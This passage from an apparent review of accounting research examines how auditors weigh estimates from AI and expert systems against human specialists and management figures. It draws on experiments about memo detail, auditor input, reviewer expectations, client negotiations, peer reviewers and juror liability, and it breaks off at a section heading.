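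Managers' ratings of the assumptions are more informative. A detailed memo raised managers' agreement with the system's assumptions by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and each additional point was associated with an adjustment about $6.2 million larger. A detailed memo from human specialists barely changed agreement with their assumptions, but managers who read it proposed smaller adjustments on average.

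Managers also rated how subjective the assumptions were. Among those with detailed memos, the average was 5.63 out of 7 for the specialists and 4.29 for the system. The travel forecast was the same in both cases, and no one can observe how much people will drive in future. Managers apparently found it more objective when they thought a program had made it. If so, a detailed memo may remove their unwarranted doubt about the system but make them too confident in it.

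The case has no correct reserve, so the experiment can't show whether the changes improved the audit. If $588 million was the right figure, the detailed memo brought managers who had the system's evidence closer to it and moved those who had the specialists' evidence further away. If management was right about people's habits, the reverse is true. The experiment shows that detail may lead auditors to treat the two sources alike, which would reduce bias against the system but not necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

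A longer memo also helps only if auditors read it. Commerford and Holman excluded 13 participants who completed the case in under 11 minutes, too quickly to have read it properly. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about explanations, but some busy auditors read just as hastily. Griffith (2018), which Commerford and Holman cite, found that auditors sometimes just scan specialists' memos for the conclusion.

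### Letting auditors choose inputs

An auditor who supplies an input may improve the system's figure. In the earlier example of a $10 million loan, an auditor who replaces an outdated $9 million appraisal of the collateral with a reliable $8 million one doubles the expected loss. The auditor then has good reason to rely on the new figure more than on the old one.

But people may also rely more on a figure simply because they helped produce it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) examined how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI to estimate an asset's fair value, the price it would fetch in a sale. They linked reliance to perceived control and to locus of control, a person's general belief about whether outcomes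 depend on their own actions or on outside forces.

In an earlier experiment by Kathryn Holmstrom, one of the study's co-authors, the auditor's input could not improve the figure. Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, asked 161 auditors from two of the four largest firms, nearly all of them seniors, to assess a company's provision for warranty repairs. The audit firm's estimate was materially higher than management's.

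Holmstrom varied two features:

- **How visible the method was.** Some auditors read that a predictive model in a data analytics tool had produced the estimate, and they saw only its inputs and result. Others read that it came from a calculation in Excel, and they saw the calculation too.
- **Who chose an important input.** Some auditors decided which product characteristics should affect the expected cost of repairs and briefly explained their choice. Others read that their team had already decided.

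In the paper-based experiment, auditors who made the choice opened a matching sealed envelope containing the resulting estimate. Every envelope contained the same dollar amount, but the auditors did not know this. Holmstrom therefore tested the effect of feeling involved separately from any benefit of the auditor's knowledge.

Auditors who chose the input reported more control over the estimate and a stronger sense that it was their own, which Holmstrom calls psychological ownership. Those who saw the calculation reported a better understanding of the estimate. But neither feature noticeably affected auditors' conclusions in the full sample.

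The table shows auditors' ratings, on an 11-point scale, of how likely management's provision was to be materially wrong. A higher rating means they gave more weight to the firm's estimate. The figures cover the 152 auditors who gave usable answers to the relevant questions.

| Auditors | Visible method, team chose | Visible method, auditor chose | Hidden method, team chose | Hidden method, auditor chose |
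|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (152) | 5.55 | 5.31 | 5.66 | 5.28 |
| More familiar with warranties (61) | 5.69 | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.38 |
| Less familiar with warranties (91) | 5.46 | 5.26 | 6.48 | 5.22 |

Across all auditors, the average was 5.44 with a visible method and 5.46 with a hidden one. The data rule out an average effect of much more than three quarters of a point in either direction. This is evidence against the idea that auditors distrust a method whenever they can't see how it works. Ulla and Commerford's finding that auditors prefer learning algorithms under higher uncertainty is further evidence against it, since these algorithms are usually harder to inspect than fixed ones.

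#### What familiarity changed

Holmstrom found the predicted pattern only among auditors who were more familiar with warranties (p = 0.044). These auditors gave the least weight to the estimate when the method was hidden and the team had chosen the input. The average weight rose from 4.08 to 5.38 when the auditors chose the input themselves, but this increase was not significant on its own (p = 0.123).

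Auditors who were less familiar with warranties showed the opposite pattern. They gave the hidden method the most weight when they did not choose the input, and choosing it reduced the average weight from 6.48 to 5.22. Holmstrom suggests that these auditors may have accepted the estimate blindly because they did not know what to question. Having to think about the input may have made them more careful.

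If both explanations are right, the same feature corrected under-reliance in one group and over-reliance in the other. But the data support this only weakly. Holmstrom divided the auditors by familiarity after finding no effect in the whole sample, and the test of whether familiarity changed the pattern gave a p-value of 0.085. The average of 4.08 came from only 12 auditors. The warranty case also had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether 4.08, 5.3 or 6.48 was the most suitable level of concern.

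#### When input could improve judgement

Other research suggests that involvement can make auditors more critical as well as more comfortable. *The human factor in the audit technology transformation*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that auditors felt less ownership of data analytics tests they inherited than of tests they developed themselves, and acted less sceptically as a result.

Not every auditor can build their own tests, and a firm would not want hundreds of versions of the same tool. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports an alternative from Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers behind a related paper. He advises firms to record how they developed a test and share that record with everyone who will use the test. This would give users some of the knowledge that developers gain by building it. However, the research concerns tests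 for signs of fraud, and auditors may respond differently to a system that proposes an amount.

User input also creates a risk, because an auditor who can set the probability of default can try several values until the result is close to management's figure. With collateral of $9 million, the $10 million loan has an expected loss of $0.15 million at a 15% chance of default and $0.25 million at 25%. If management has recorded $0.15 million, an auditor who would rather avoid an argument can enter 15% and report that the system's estimate matches. The match adds no evidence, because the auditor chose the input to produce it.

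A firm could test whether auditors' input improves judgement on old loans with known losses. For each loan, it would record the system's estimate with standard inputs, its estimate with the auditor's inputs, and the auditor's final figure. If the auditors' inputs bring the system's estimate closer to the actual losses, auditors are adding useful knowledge. If the estimate is no closer but auditors follow it more, giving input has only made them more comfortable with the system. This comparison was not possible in Holmstrom's experiment, because the system gave the same number whatever auditors chose.

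### Confidence in one's own skills

Peecher and colleagues found that after auditors wrote about their own weakest skills, they discounted advice from a specialist who relied on AI, but they did not do so after writing about their strongest skills. The writing exercise did not change the system or its explanation.

Peecher and colleagues worked with several large audit firms in the Netherlands and collected the answers on paper, in person, to limit distractions. According to Gies Business, participants thought the writing exercise and the audit case were unrelated, which makes it less likely that they guessed the study's purpose and adjusted their answers to fit. Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, told Gies Business that the effects "came out really strong". Neither Gies Business nor the researchers' own article gives the number of participants or the size of the effects, so readers cannot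 compare the effects with the dollar amounts in the other experiments.

#### Why the neutral group matters

In the first experiment, every auditor wrote about either strong or weak skills. A difference between these groups could mean that thinking about strengths reduced a discount that auditors normally apply, or that thinking about weaknesses created one. In the second case, a firm could simply avoid reminding auditors of their weaknesses.

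The neutral group in the second experiment wrote about what they saw on their way to work. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did, so the exercise had an effect beyond avoiding a harmful reminder. The result fits the researchers' view that many auditors already feel inadequate in digital skills, but it also fits the simpler explanation that thinking about their strengths makes people more open to advice from anyone.

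*Coping with changing skill requirements* offers some evidence for the researchers' view. Without the exercise, heavier use of AI lowered auditors' opinion of the specialist, and a general reluctance to take advice would not explain this.

#### Good advice by design

In this case, unlike the insurance and warranty cases, the advice clearly pointed in the right direction, because management's discount rate was aggressive by design. Auditors who gave the advice less weight became more willing to accept an aggressive estimate. Peecher and colleagues can therefore reasonably claim that the exercise improved judgement in this case, rather than only increasing reliance.

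The claim covers only good advice, because the specialist's advice was sound in every version of the experiments. Suppose the specialist's AI tool had compared the client with companies in a much safer industry and wrongly approved management's rate. Auditors who felt secure in their skills might have questioned the comparison with more confidence, or they might have accepted it more easily because they no longer felt threatened. A firm would need to know which is true before using the exercise widely, because it can't guarantee that its AI tools will always be right.

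Auditors did the writing exercise immediately before the case, but an audit takes months, so a firm would need to know how long the effect lasts. The researchers also suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that auditors lack expertise. This is sensible and inexpensive, but the experiments did not test it.

Peecher and colleagues say that the exercise does not replace training in AI. Holmstrom's tentative results give a reason to take this seriously, because the auditors who knew least about warranties gave the most weight to an estimate whose method they couldn't see and whose inputs they hadn't chosen. To recognise a bad estimate, such auditors would need to learn more about both warranties and the model, and feeling more confident would not help them.

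## Answering to supervisors and reviewers inside the firm

In most of the experiments described so far, an auditor reads a case, proposes an amount and is finished. On a real audit, a manager and a partner will read the senior's conclusion, question it and perhaps change it. The senior knows this from the start, so when deciding how far to follow a system, the senior also guesses what the manager and partner will accept.

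### How review shapes a junior's judgement

The senior writes up the facts, the calculation and the conclusion in the audit file. The manager reads the file and sends back written questions, called review notes, which the senior must answer before the manager signs off. The partner concentrates on judgements that could change the audit opinion, such as those about a large allowance. On audits of listed companies, a partner from outside the team must also approve the work before the firm issues its report. Auditing standards require a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand.

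Reviewers rarely meet the borrower and mostly judge the reasoning in the file, so a correct conclusion that is poorly explained can cause a senior more trouble than a wrong one that is well explained.

Suppose a system puts the expected loss on a $10 million loan at $0.4 million, but the senior thinks $0.2 million is right. If the senior adopts the system's figure, the file contains a supporting printout from a tool the firm has approved, and the manager may have few questions. If the senior overrides it, the printout contradicts the conclusion, and the senior has to explain why. That is difficult if the reason is hard to document, such as a good impression from a factory visit. But if management has also recorded $0.2 million, using the system's figure means the manager has to ask the client for an adjustment, which some managers will be more willing to do than others.

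### The acceptability heuristic

In psychology, accountability is a person's expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone who may evaluate them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued in 1985 that people often cope with it by using the acceptability heuristic, which means choosing a judgement they are reasonably confident the people they answer to will accept. This saves effort, and it gives good results when those people are well informed.

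How people respond to being reviewed depends largely on whether they know the reviewer's view in advance. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) describes research on both situations. People who don't know the view tend to criticise their own reasoning and try to anticipate objections. Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995) found that auditors in this position justified their conclusions more thoroughly than auditors who expected no review. People who do know the view can simply move towards it. Wilks (2002) asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business, and those who knew their supervisor's opinion were more likely to provide evidence that agreed with it.

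A simple model shows what this can do to reliance. Suppose the senior wants to be accurate but also wants the reviewer to accept the figure, and dislikes large departures from either goal much more than small ones. If the senior minimises the sum of the two squared distances, with a weight of *k* on the reviewer's acceptance, the result is

final figure = (best estimate + k × figure the reviewer would accept) ÷ (1 + k)

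Suppose the senior's initial judgement on a loan is $0.2 million, the system's figure is $0.4 million, and the evidence justifies a weight of advice of 0.25, which makes the best estimate $0.25 million. Let *k* be 1. If the senior expects the reviewer to favour the system's figure, the final figure is $0.325 million and the weight of advice is 0.625, so the senior over-relies on the system. If the senior expects the reviewer to favour management's $0.2 million, the final figure is $0.225 million and the weight is 0.125, so the senior under-relies on it.

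### Why expert-system output can look acceptable

Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors’ reliance on expert system output*, applied Tetlock's idea to auditors who were evaluating loan loss reserves. An expert system contains experts' knowledge, so auditors can expect their superiors to accept its output. Auditors who stop thinking at that point will rely on the output more than is warranted. Swinney also argued that because accounting firms are conservative, negative output (presumably output that points to unpaid loans and a larger reserve) should be more acceptable than positive output, and auditors should over-rely on it more. As predicted, auditors over-relied on the output, and relied on it more when it was negative.

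The argument fits a program like CFILE especially well, because its builders aimed to match partners' judgements. A senior who followed CFILE was, in effect, giving the reviewing partner another partner's judgement. This could also remove one benefit of review, which is that a senior who doesn't know the manager's view normally has a reason to think harder. The program's output gives the senior a respectable view to adopt instead.

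It applies less well to a model trained on old loans. Such a model learned from borrowers' behaviour rather than partners' opinions, so its output looks acceptable mainly because the firm has approved the tool.

#### What counts as over-reliance

Swinney's abstract gives the direction of the two effects but not their size, the number or rank of the auditors, or the standard for "overrely". The standard matters most, because it could be any of these:

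- **The correct answer.** If the output was wrong and auditors followed it anyway, they made worse judgements because of the system.
- **The judgement of auditors without the system.** Auditors who saw the output may have ended up closer to it than auditors who did not. This shows that the output had an influence, which is a fault only if the output was worse than the auditors' own judgement.
- **The judgement of experts.** Auditors may have followed the output further than experienced partners would have. Partners can be wrong too, and they may distrust a system for poor reasons.

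It is also uncertain whether accountability caused the over-reliance. To show that it did, an experiment would need to compare auditors who expected a review with auditors who did not. Without that comparison, laziness, inexperience or a well-founded belief that the system was more accurate could also explain the result.

#### Bad news from the system

Auditors may also give more weight to negative information than to positive, whatever its source. *Analysis of Auditors’ Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information* proposes that auditors anchor on their initial mindset and adjust too little from it. An auditor who starts out suspicious would then give more weight to a negative conclusion, whether it came from a colleague, a newspaper or an expert system.

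Relying more on negative output than on positive output can be a serious mistake. In the earlier test of 100 loans, System B flags ten, six of them bad, so its negative output is right 60% of the time. It clears the other 90, of which 86 are good, so its positive output is right about 96% of the time. An auditor who trusted the flags more than the clearances would be trusting the less accurate output. A flag is a good reason to read the loan file, but not to record the full allowance without reading it.

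*Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, by contrast, starts from evidence, some of it from well-publicised frauds, that auditors sometimes put too much trust in weak evidence that supports a clean opinion. Favourable evidence lets the team finish on time and avoid an argument with the client. Auditors therefore face pressure to accept such evidence as well as pressure to be cautious, and a supervisor can strengthen either.

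### When the partner's preference is known

Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, tested what happens when auditors know a supervisor's preference and also have a tool that the firm has promoted as advanced. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that 84 external auditors, recruited through one researcher's professional network, made a preliminary judgement about the fair value of a client's business unit as part of a goodwill impairment test.

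Goodwill is the amount a company paid for a business beyond the value of the assets it could identify. The company has to write goodwill down if the unit it belongs to is now worth less than its recorded value. For example, if a unit is recorded at $100 million and management values it at $105 million, there is no write-down. If an auditor finds errors that reduce management's value to $92 million, the company has to write off $8 million.

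In the experiment, management's valuation likewise supported the goodwill without any write-down, but Koreff and Perreault had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions in the case that implied the value was too high. They told some auditors that the engagement partner considered previous audits too sceptical, and others that the partner considered them not sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

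When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors gave too much weight to evidence that supported management's value if the description made the tool sound sophisticated, but not if it made the same tool sound less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description made no difference.

Koreff and Perreault attribute this to how auditors expected their supervising partner to evaluate them. When the tool was sophisticated, auditors thought the partner would look more favorably on a conclusion that suited the client. When the partner was worried about missed misstatements, the auditors' own fear of loss outweighed any impression the tool made. They also refer to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature spreads to unrelated ones.

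The description of the tool contained no information about the client's business unit, yet it made a lenient conclusion easier to defend. This is awkward for firms, which praise their tools partly to overcome auditors' reluctance to use them. Here the praise helped auditors give a partner the wrong answer. Because the case contained planted errors, it had a better and a worse conclusion, which makes this a clearer failure than a change in reliance alone would be.

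Accounting Today reports the direction of the effect but no averages. If the 84 auditors were spread evenly, each of the four groups had 21 people. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large for this kind of experiment. A single result from a small sample can also overstate the true effect. The experiment shows how auditors treated the evidence in the file, which is not quite the same as how far they would follow a system that proposed its own value.

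### Headquarters and colleagues

A senior also picks up signals from people who will never review the file. UNSW BusinessThink's *Understanding auditor behaviour* describes auditors as "socially minded" and says their relationships with colleagues and superiors can affect how they behave. Wu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *AI Adoption in Auditing*, measured some of these influences at the accounting firm Baker Tilly China.

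In June 2021, Wu sent a questionnaire to all 459 auditors in four of the firm's branches and received 161 usable responses. The auditors had about five years' relevant experience on average. They rated their willingness to use AI in joint audits, in which more than one firm audits the same client. They also rated how useful and easy to use they thought AI was, and how far they thought headquarters, clients, regulators and fellow auditors accepted or supported it. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

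The table shows the results of the statistical model that included all these factors and the auditor's experience. The odds ratios are calculated here from Wu's coefficients. A ratio of 1.8 means that each extra point on the scale was associated with 80% higher odds that the auditor rated their own willingness higher.

| Factor, as the auditor perceived it | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by headquarters | 1.80 | 0.001 |
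| Acceptance by clients | 1.96 | below 0.001 |
| Support from regulators | 1.46 | 0.053 |
| Acceptance by fellow auditors | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Usefulness of AI | 1.26 | 0.39 |
| Ease of use | 1.73 | 0.001 |

Headquarters' views affected auditors' willingness to use AI, but fellow auditors' views apparently did not. The acceptability heuristic would predict this, because headquarters has authority over an auditor's career and colleagues do not. In a model with only usefulness and ease of use, auditors who considered AI more useful were clearly more willing to use it. More surprisingly, usefulness no longer had a clear effect once Wu accounted for what others thought. In a related survey of 159 auditors, none of four kinds of perceived risk, such as security or technical problems, predicted willingness to use AI.

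Wu's results do not show that auditors ignore whether AI works. Auditors may consider it useful partly because headquarters has endorsed it, in which case the model's estimate of headquarters' influence includes some of the effect of usefulness. Each auditor also rated both their own attitude and other people's, so an enthusiast may have rated everyone else as enthusiastic. Most importantly, Wu asked about willingness to use AI in general, and an auditor can welcome a new tool because headquarters likes it but still reject its figure for a particular loan.

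Wu found that auditors in the Kunming branch who thought their peers accepted AI were much more willing to use it, but found no such link in the other three branches after allowing for other factors. The Kunming result could reflect a local culture or, with only 38 participants there, chance. A manager Wu interviewed said good results at another branch were "like a stamp of approval".

Colleagues may influence auditors more when they report failures. In a 2023 experiment by Commerford and others, cited by Aghazadeh and colleagues, auditors who received second-hand information highlighting specialists' errors then discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from human specialists. Word of one bad loan grade could therefore spread through an office and reduce reliance on a system with a good overall record.

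### Estimates that other people will examine

Aghazadeh and colleagues studied how being answerable affects company managers rather than auditors. Managers make operating decisions, such as whether to sell a building, and reporting decisions, such as what value to give the building in the accounts. Because outsiders examine reported values, managers face more pressure to justify reporting decisions than operating ones.

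The participants were 410 people recruited online, not managers or auditors. They imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report on a business loan application. Each then received advice from an estate agent or a valuation algorithm, which always valued the house at 6% below the participant's own estimate. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate to within $5,000. The table shows the average weight of advice.

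| Purpose and adviser | No accuracy rate | Accuracy rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell, estate agent | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
| Deciding whether to sell, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application, estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that the groups were of equal size.

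When participants were given no accuracy rate, they relied more on the algorithm for the loan application than for the decision to sell. A second experiment may explain this difference. In it, 101 people completing the loan application could choose between the estate agent and the algorithm. Those who wanted an accurate estimate preferred the estate agent on average, while those who wanted an objective one had no clear preference. Participants also thought that humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. Someone worried about looking biased may therefore choose an algorithm because it is easier to defend, even if they think it makes more mistakes.

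The accuracy rate increased reliance on the estate agent in both situations, but it increased reliance on the algorithm only when participants were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny examine an adviser more critically, so a 90% accuracy rate draws their attention to the other 10%. They think people forgive such errors less readily in an algorithm. Reliance on the algorithm may instead have already been so high that it had little room to rise, though reliance on the estate agent was 0.79, which shows that there was some room.

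All the groups probably gave the advice too little weight once they knew the accuracy rate. If 90% of an adviser's errors fall within $5,000 and the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about $3,000. If a participant's own errors have a standard deviation of $15,000, or 5% of the value of a $300,000 house, and the two sets of errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate weight on the advice is 0.96. Under these assumptions, publishing the accuracy rate brought people closer to the right weight in three of the four situations and had no effect in the fourth.

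These results apply to auditors only by analogy, because a loan officer is a stranger, whereas an audit manager belongs to the firm that approved the tool. Participants also felt only mild pressure to justify the advice, with their concern averaging 3.82 out of 7 for the loan application and 3.44 for the decision to sell. The evidence that the accuracy rate had a different effect for the algorithm in the two situations is weak, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.06. Still, a firm that publishes a system's error record shouldn't assume that doing so will make auditors who expect a review rely on the system more.

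### Over-reliance and discounting can both occur

Swinney found that auditors relied too much on an expert system, while *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* found that auditors discounted an AI system's evidence. The studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

Auditors can discount an expert system, by relying on it less than they would on human specialists, and still over-rely on it, by giving its evidence more weight than its accuracy justifies. When management had a structured process, auditors adopted 40% of the system's $28 million correction, compared with 71% of the specialists' correction. If the right correction had been $7 million, or 25% of the system's figure, the auditors with the system's evidence would have done both. The case had no correct allowance, so nobody can rule this out.

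The systems also differed. Swinney's argument depends on auditors recognising the output as the work of experts, but auditors in the later experiment doubted the AI system's expertise. Even a short description of an algorithm changed auditors' reliance in the experiments by Ulla and Commerford, so there is little reason to expect auditors to respond in the same way to a program built from partners' rules and to a proprietary AI system.

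The most important difference is probably that in the later experiment, a confident client defended a different figure. Swinney's explanation concerns what the audit firm will accept and does not depend on the client disagreeing. A senior may follow a system readily when its output only has to satisfy the audit manager, but less readily when the manager will have to defend it against the client.

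Auditors in the later experiment discounted the system's output even though it called for a larger allowance, the kind of output that Swinney thought a cautious firm would find most acceptable. This doesn't refute Swinney, who compared negative with positive output, because the later experiment included no positive output. But it suggests that a firm's general caution is not enough to make auditors accept every negative figure from a computer.

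### What a firm could observe

A firm could find out which pattern it has by recording the system's figure, management's figure, the senior's final judgement and the reviewer's name for each estimate, and comparing how often seniors accept the system's figure in different circumstances. The table below uses invented data to show acceptance rates for seniors reporting to each of two managers. Each percentage is based on 50 loans.

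| Reviewing manager | System's figure is above management's | System's figure is at or below management's |
|---|---|---|
| Known to dislike late adjustments | 40% | 90% |
| Known to be cautious | 84% | 60% |

If the loans are similar, the system should be about equally accurate for both managers, so its quality can't explain the 44-percentage-point gap in the first column. The seniors seem to be adapting to the reviewer. With 50 loans per group, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 points, so a firm would need to pool results over several audits before drawing conclusions about any one manager. It would also have to check that the cautious manager doesn't have riskier clients. A useful test is to compare a team's results before and after it gets a new manager while keeping the same client and system.

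The timing of changes also helps explain why seniors depart from the system's figure. If they often accept the figure at first and abandon it after a review note, the manager is responsible for the change. If they abandon it before anyone has commented, they may be anticipating the manager's reaction or simply disagreeing with the system. The file won't be enough to distinguish between these two explanations unless the senior records a judgement before learning who will review it.

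A firm cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether seniors rely on an expert system too much or too little. For loans, it can eventually check which outputs proved roughly right, and if seniors accepted those no more often than the others, they were not using their own knowledge of the borrower. For goodwill or a patent, the firm could instead plant errors in practice cases, as Koreff and Perreault did, and see whether seniors still find them when they know what the partner would prefer.

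## How clients, inspectors and courts respond

People outside the audit firm may also question an auditor's choice between the system's figure and management's. The client's finance chief may dispute it within days, an inspector may review it a year later, and a court may examine it after the borrower fails. Inspectors and courts rely heavily on what the auditor wrote down at the time.

### The record of a disputed figure

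An outside auditor can follow how the team used a system's output only if the file records the evidence considered, the contradiction between the figures, the reason for the choice and the reviewer's agreement. The invented entry below concerns a $10 million loan secured on a warehouse, with a 20% chance of default.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figures | Management: $0.20 million. System: $0.40 million (version and inputs attached). Senior's own figure before seeing the system's: $0.20 million. |
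| Evidence considered | The bank's September appraisal of $9.0 million; an index of retail property prices, down 11% since then; three sales of nearby warehouses since September, at prices about 4% lower. |
| Contradiction | Both figures assume a 20% chance of default. The gap comes entirely from the collateral, which management values at $9.0 million and the system at $8.0 million. |
| Decision and reason | Accept neither figure. The system applied a retail index to a warehouse, and management ignored the fall in prices. The three sales support a value of $8.6 million and an expected loss of $0.28 million. Propose an adjustment of $0.08 million. |
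| Review | The manager checked the three sales and agrees. The senior has reported the wrong index to the tool's owner. |

An outsider could check this entry by looking up three sales. A note that the team had "considered the system's output and judged it inappropriate" would record the override, but nobody could assess the decision from it. Accepting the system's output needs the same detail, because a senior who adopted $0.40 million without looking at the inputs would have put a figure based on the wrong index into the accounts.

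### What executives do with an adjustment

The client's chief financial officer can record a proposed adjustment, offer to record part of it, or refuse. Audit seniors in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* expected management to resist adjustments based mainly on a system. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2024) asked executives about this in *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence*.

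Their experiment had 115 participants, 62% of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. Each participant read that an auditor wanted to reduce the value of a fictitious company's patent. The company and the auditor had each produced an estimate using either human specialists or AI, which made four groups. Participants rated how reasonable the auditor's valuation was and decided how far to move the patent's value towards it.

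At companies that used AI themselves, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system rather than from people. The Wisconsin School of Business reports the difference as $1,045,391. Executives at companies that used only human specialists rated the two sources about equally reasonable. In Goizueta Business School's *#Expert Research*, Estep explains that a company's own use of AI signals that using it is acceptable, which makes the auditor's AI-generated figure seem more accurate.

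The seniors' fear of resistance therefore looks exaggerated, at least for clients that use AI. But a company's use of AI doesn't show that the auditor's system valued the patent well. The executives had an incentive to keep the value high, so greater willingness to reduce it probably helps on average, but executives who trust AI might accept an excessive write-down just as readily. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each group had only about 29 people.

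#### Adjustments that surprise the client

*The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Godewatta, Phang and colleagues, 2025) found a condition under which the preference reverses. The participants, also financial executives, prepared to negotiate with an audit partner over a patent. The partner's adjustment was either within or above the range the executive expected, and was supported by either AI or human specialists. The researchers measured each executive's planned counteroffer, goal and limit (the largest adjustment they would accept).

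Executives planned to concede more when AI, rather than human specialists, supported an adjustment within the expected range. The reverse was true when the adjustment was above the range. Godewatta and colleagues attribute the first result to positive feelings about AI and the second to doubts about its credibility. Executives apparently looked for weaknesses in the source when the adjustment was unexpectedly high.

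This is a problem for auditors, because a system is most useful when it finds something management did not expect. An auditor could reduce the surprise by telling the client early that the collateral looks overvalued. Godewatta and colleagues also suggest bringing further evidence and explaining how the AI reached its result. In the warehouse example, the three sales would probably persuade the client more than the system's printout would, since the client can check them. The experiment stopped before any bargaining, so it shows what executives intended to offer and not what they would have settled for.

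Clients also care about the price of the audit. In Estep's survey, managers hoped AI would make audits faster and reduce fees, although some saw that it might raise more questions to investigate. Auditors and managers interviewed for *The Data Analytics Journey* described tensions over both fees and dealings with regulators. These tensions are connected because clients want lower fees when technology reduces the auditor's work, but inspectors may see the reduced work as a shortcut.

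### Inspectors and visible effort

External reviewers include PCAOB inspectors and the practitioners who check other firms' work under the American Institute of CPAs' peer review programme. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) tested whether these reviewers judge quality by how much effort a procedure seems to have taken, a shortcut psychologists call the effort heuristic.

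The participants were audit partners and managers with experience in peer review or their own firm's quality control. In the first experiment, they averaged 17 years in auditing. Half reviewed a traditional audit procedure and half one that used data analytics, software that searches a client's transactions for exceptions. Both procedures led to the same statistical conclusions and gave the same level of assurance.

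Reviewers nevertheless rated the quality of the analytics-based work lower. The ratings covered the procedure itself, its ability to detect misstatements and its effect on legal risk. Reviewers also thought the analytics-based work took less effort, and further analysis suggested that this belief explained the lower ratings.

The reviewers in the second experiment averaged 24 years' experience. They first read a speech attributed to a respected member of the profession. One version stressed effort, while the other argued that hard work does not guarantee a good audit and that choosing and carrying out the right procedures matters more. Neither version mentioned analytics. Reviewers who read the effort speech again rated the analytics work lower, but those who read the other speech rated the two approaches about equally.

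In the Journal of Accountancy's *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020), Kaplan explained that the speech changed whether reviewers treated effort as a sign of quality and was not meant to change how much effort they saw. He acknowledged that effort generally leads to good outcomes, which is why experienced reviewers find it so natural to judge quality by effort.

That makes the speech risky if firms use it indiscriminately. The two procedures in the experiment were designed to be equally good, so equal ratings were correct. A reviewer who has just read that effort is a poor guide to quality might also be too lenient towards a team that ran a weak tool and did little else. To find out, researchers would need to include a poor analytics procedure and see whether reviewers still marked it down.

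The experiments concerned tests of transactions, and the reviewers were not PCAOB inspectors. If inspectors have the same habit when they review estimates, they could prefer an override of the system whether or not it was right, because an override leaves a memo, comparisons and records of phone calls in the file, while acceptance may leave only a printout.

Firms can show reviewers work that the engagement file does not contain. Suppose a firm spends 2,000 hours building and testing a loan model that it uses on 100 audits. That is an average of 20 hours per audit, but each file may show only the three hours the team spent running the model. Mauldin, one of the researchers, suggests that firm leaders explain this central investment when they hand over their work. Emett concludes that, for now, firms can't use analytics just to do the same quality of audit more cheaply, because reviewers may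 mark the work down. They need to make the audit better, which leaves less of the saving for clients who hope for lower fees.

### Courts and mock juries

If a company collapses, investors or lenders may sue its auditor for negligence, meaning failure to take the care a competent auditor would have taken. Most research on how courts would treat a decision aid or an AI system uses mock juries. Participants read a short case about a failed audit and judge the auditor, usually without hearing witnesses or facing any consequences.

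Jurors, real or mock, know the outcome when they evaluate an auditor's work. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, reviewed research showing that knowing about a bad outcome has a robust effect on how people evaluate auditors. In the warehouse example, if the borrower defaults and the building sells for $8.6 million, the bank loses $1.4 million. An allowance of $0.28 million then looks like a blunder, even though it was the correct expected loss. The auditor's best defense is a dated record of the evidence, because it shows what anyone could have known in January.

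#### Following or overriding a decision aid

Older studies use the term "decision aid" for any tool that recommends a judgement. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) pointed out in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes* that some firms adopted aids to create a standard they could defend in court, but that an auditor who departs from that standard may suffer for it. *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* describes an experiment with American judges based on a similar idea. The researchers expected judges to treat a firm's aid as a guide to normal audit practice, and to hold an auditor who made full use of one less liable than an auditor who had none.

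Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002), in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability*, asked how jurors would view an auditor who had followed or overridden a decision aid before an audit failed. Jurors assigned less liability to auditors who had followed a highly reliable aid and more to those who had overridden one.

This is reasonable if jurors know little else, since a reliable aid is usually right. But every such case starts from a failure, so jurors never see the overrides that prevented one. More troublingly, Rufus, in *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, found that among 226 jurors judging a tax practitioner, following the aid's recommendation reduced liability regardless of how reliable the aid was. If the same holds for auditors, following a poor system protects them legally as much as following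 a good one.

#### When the tool is AI

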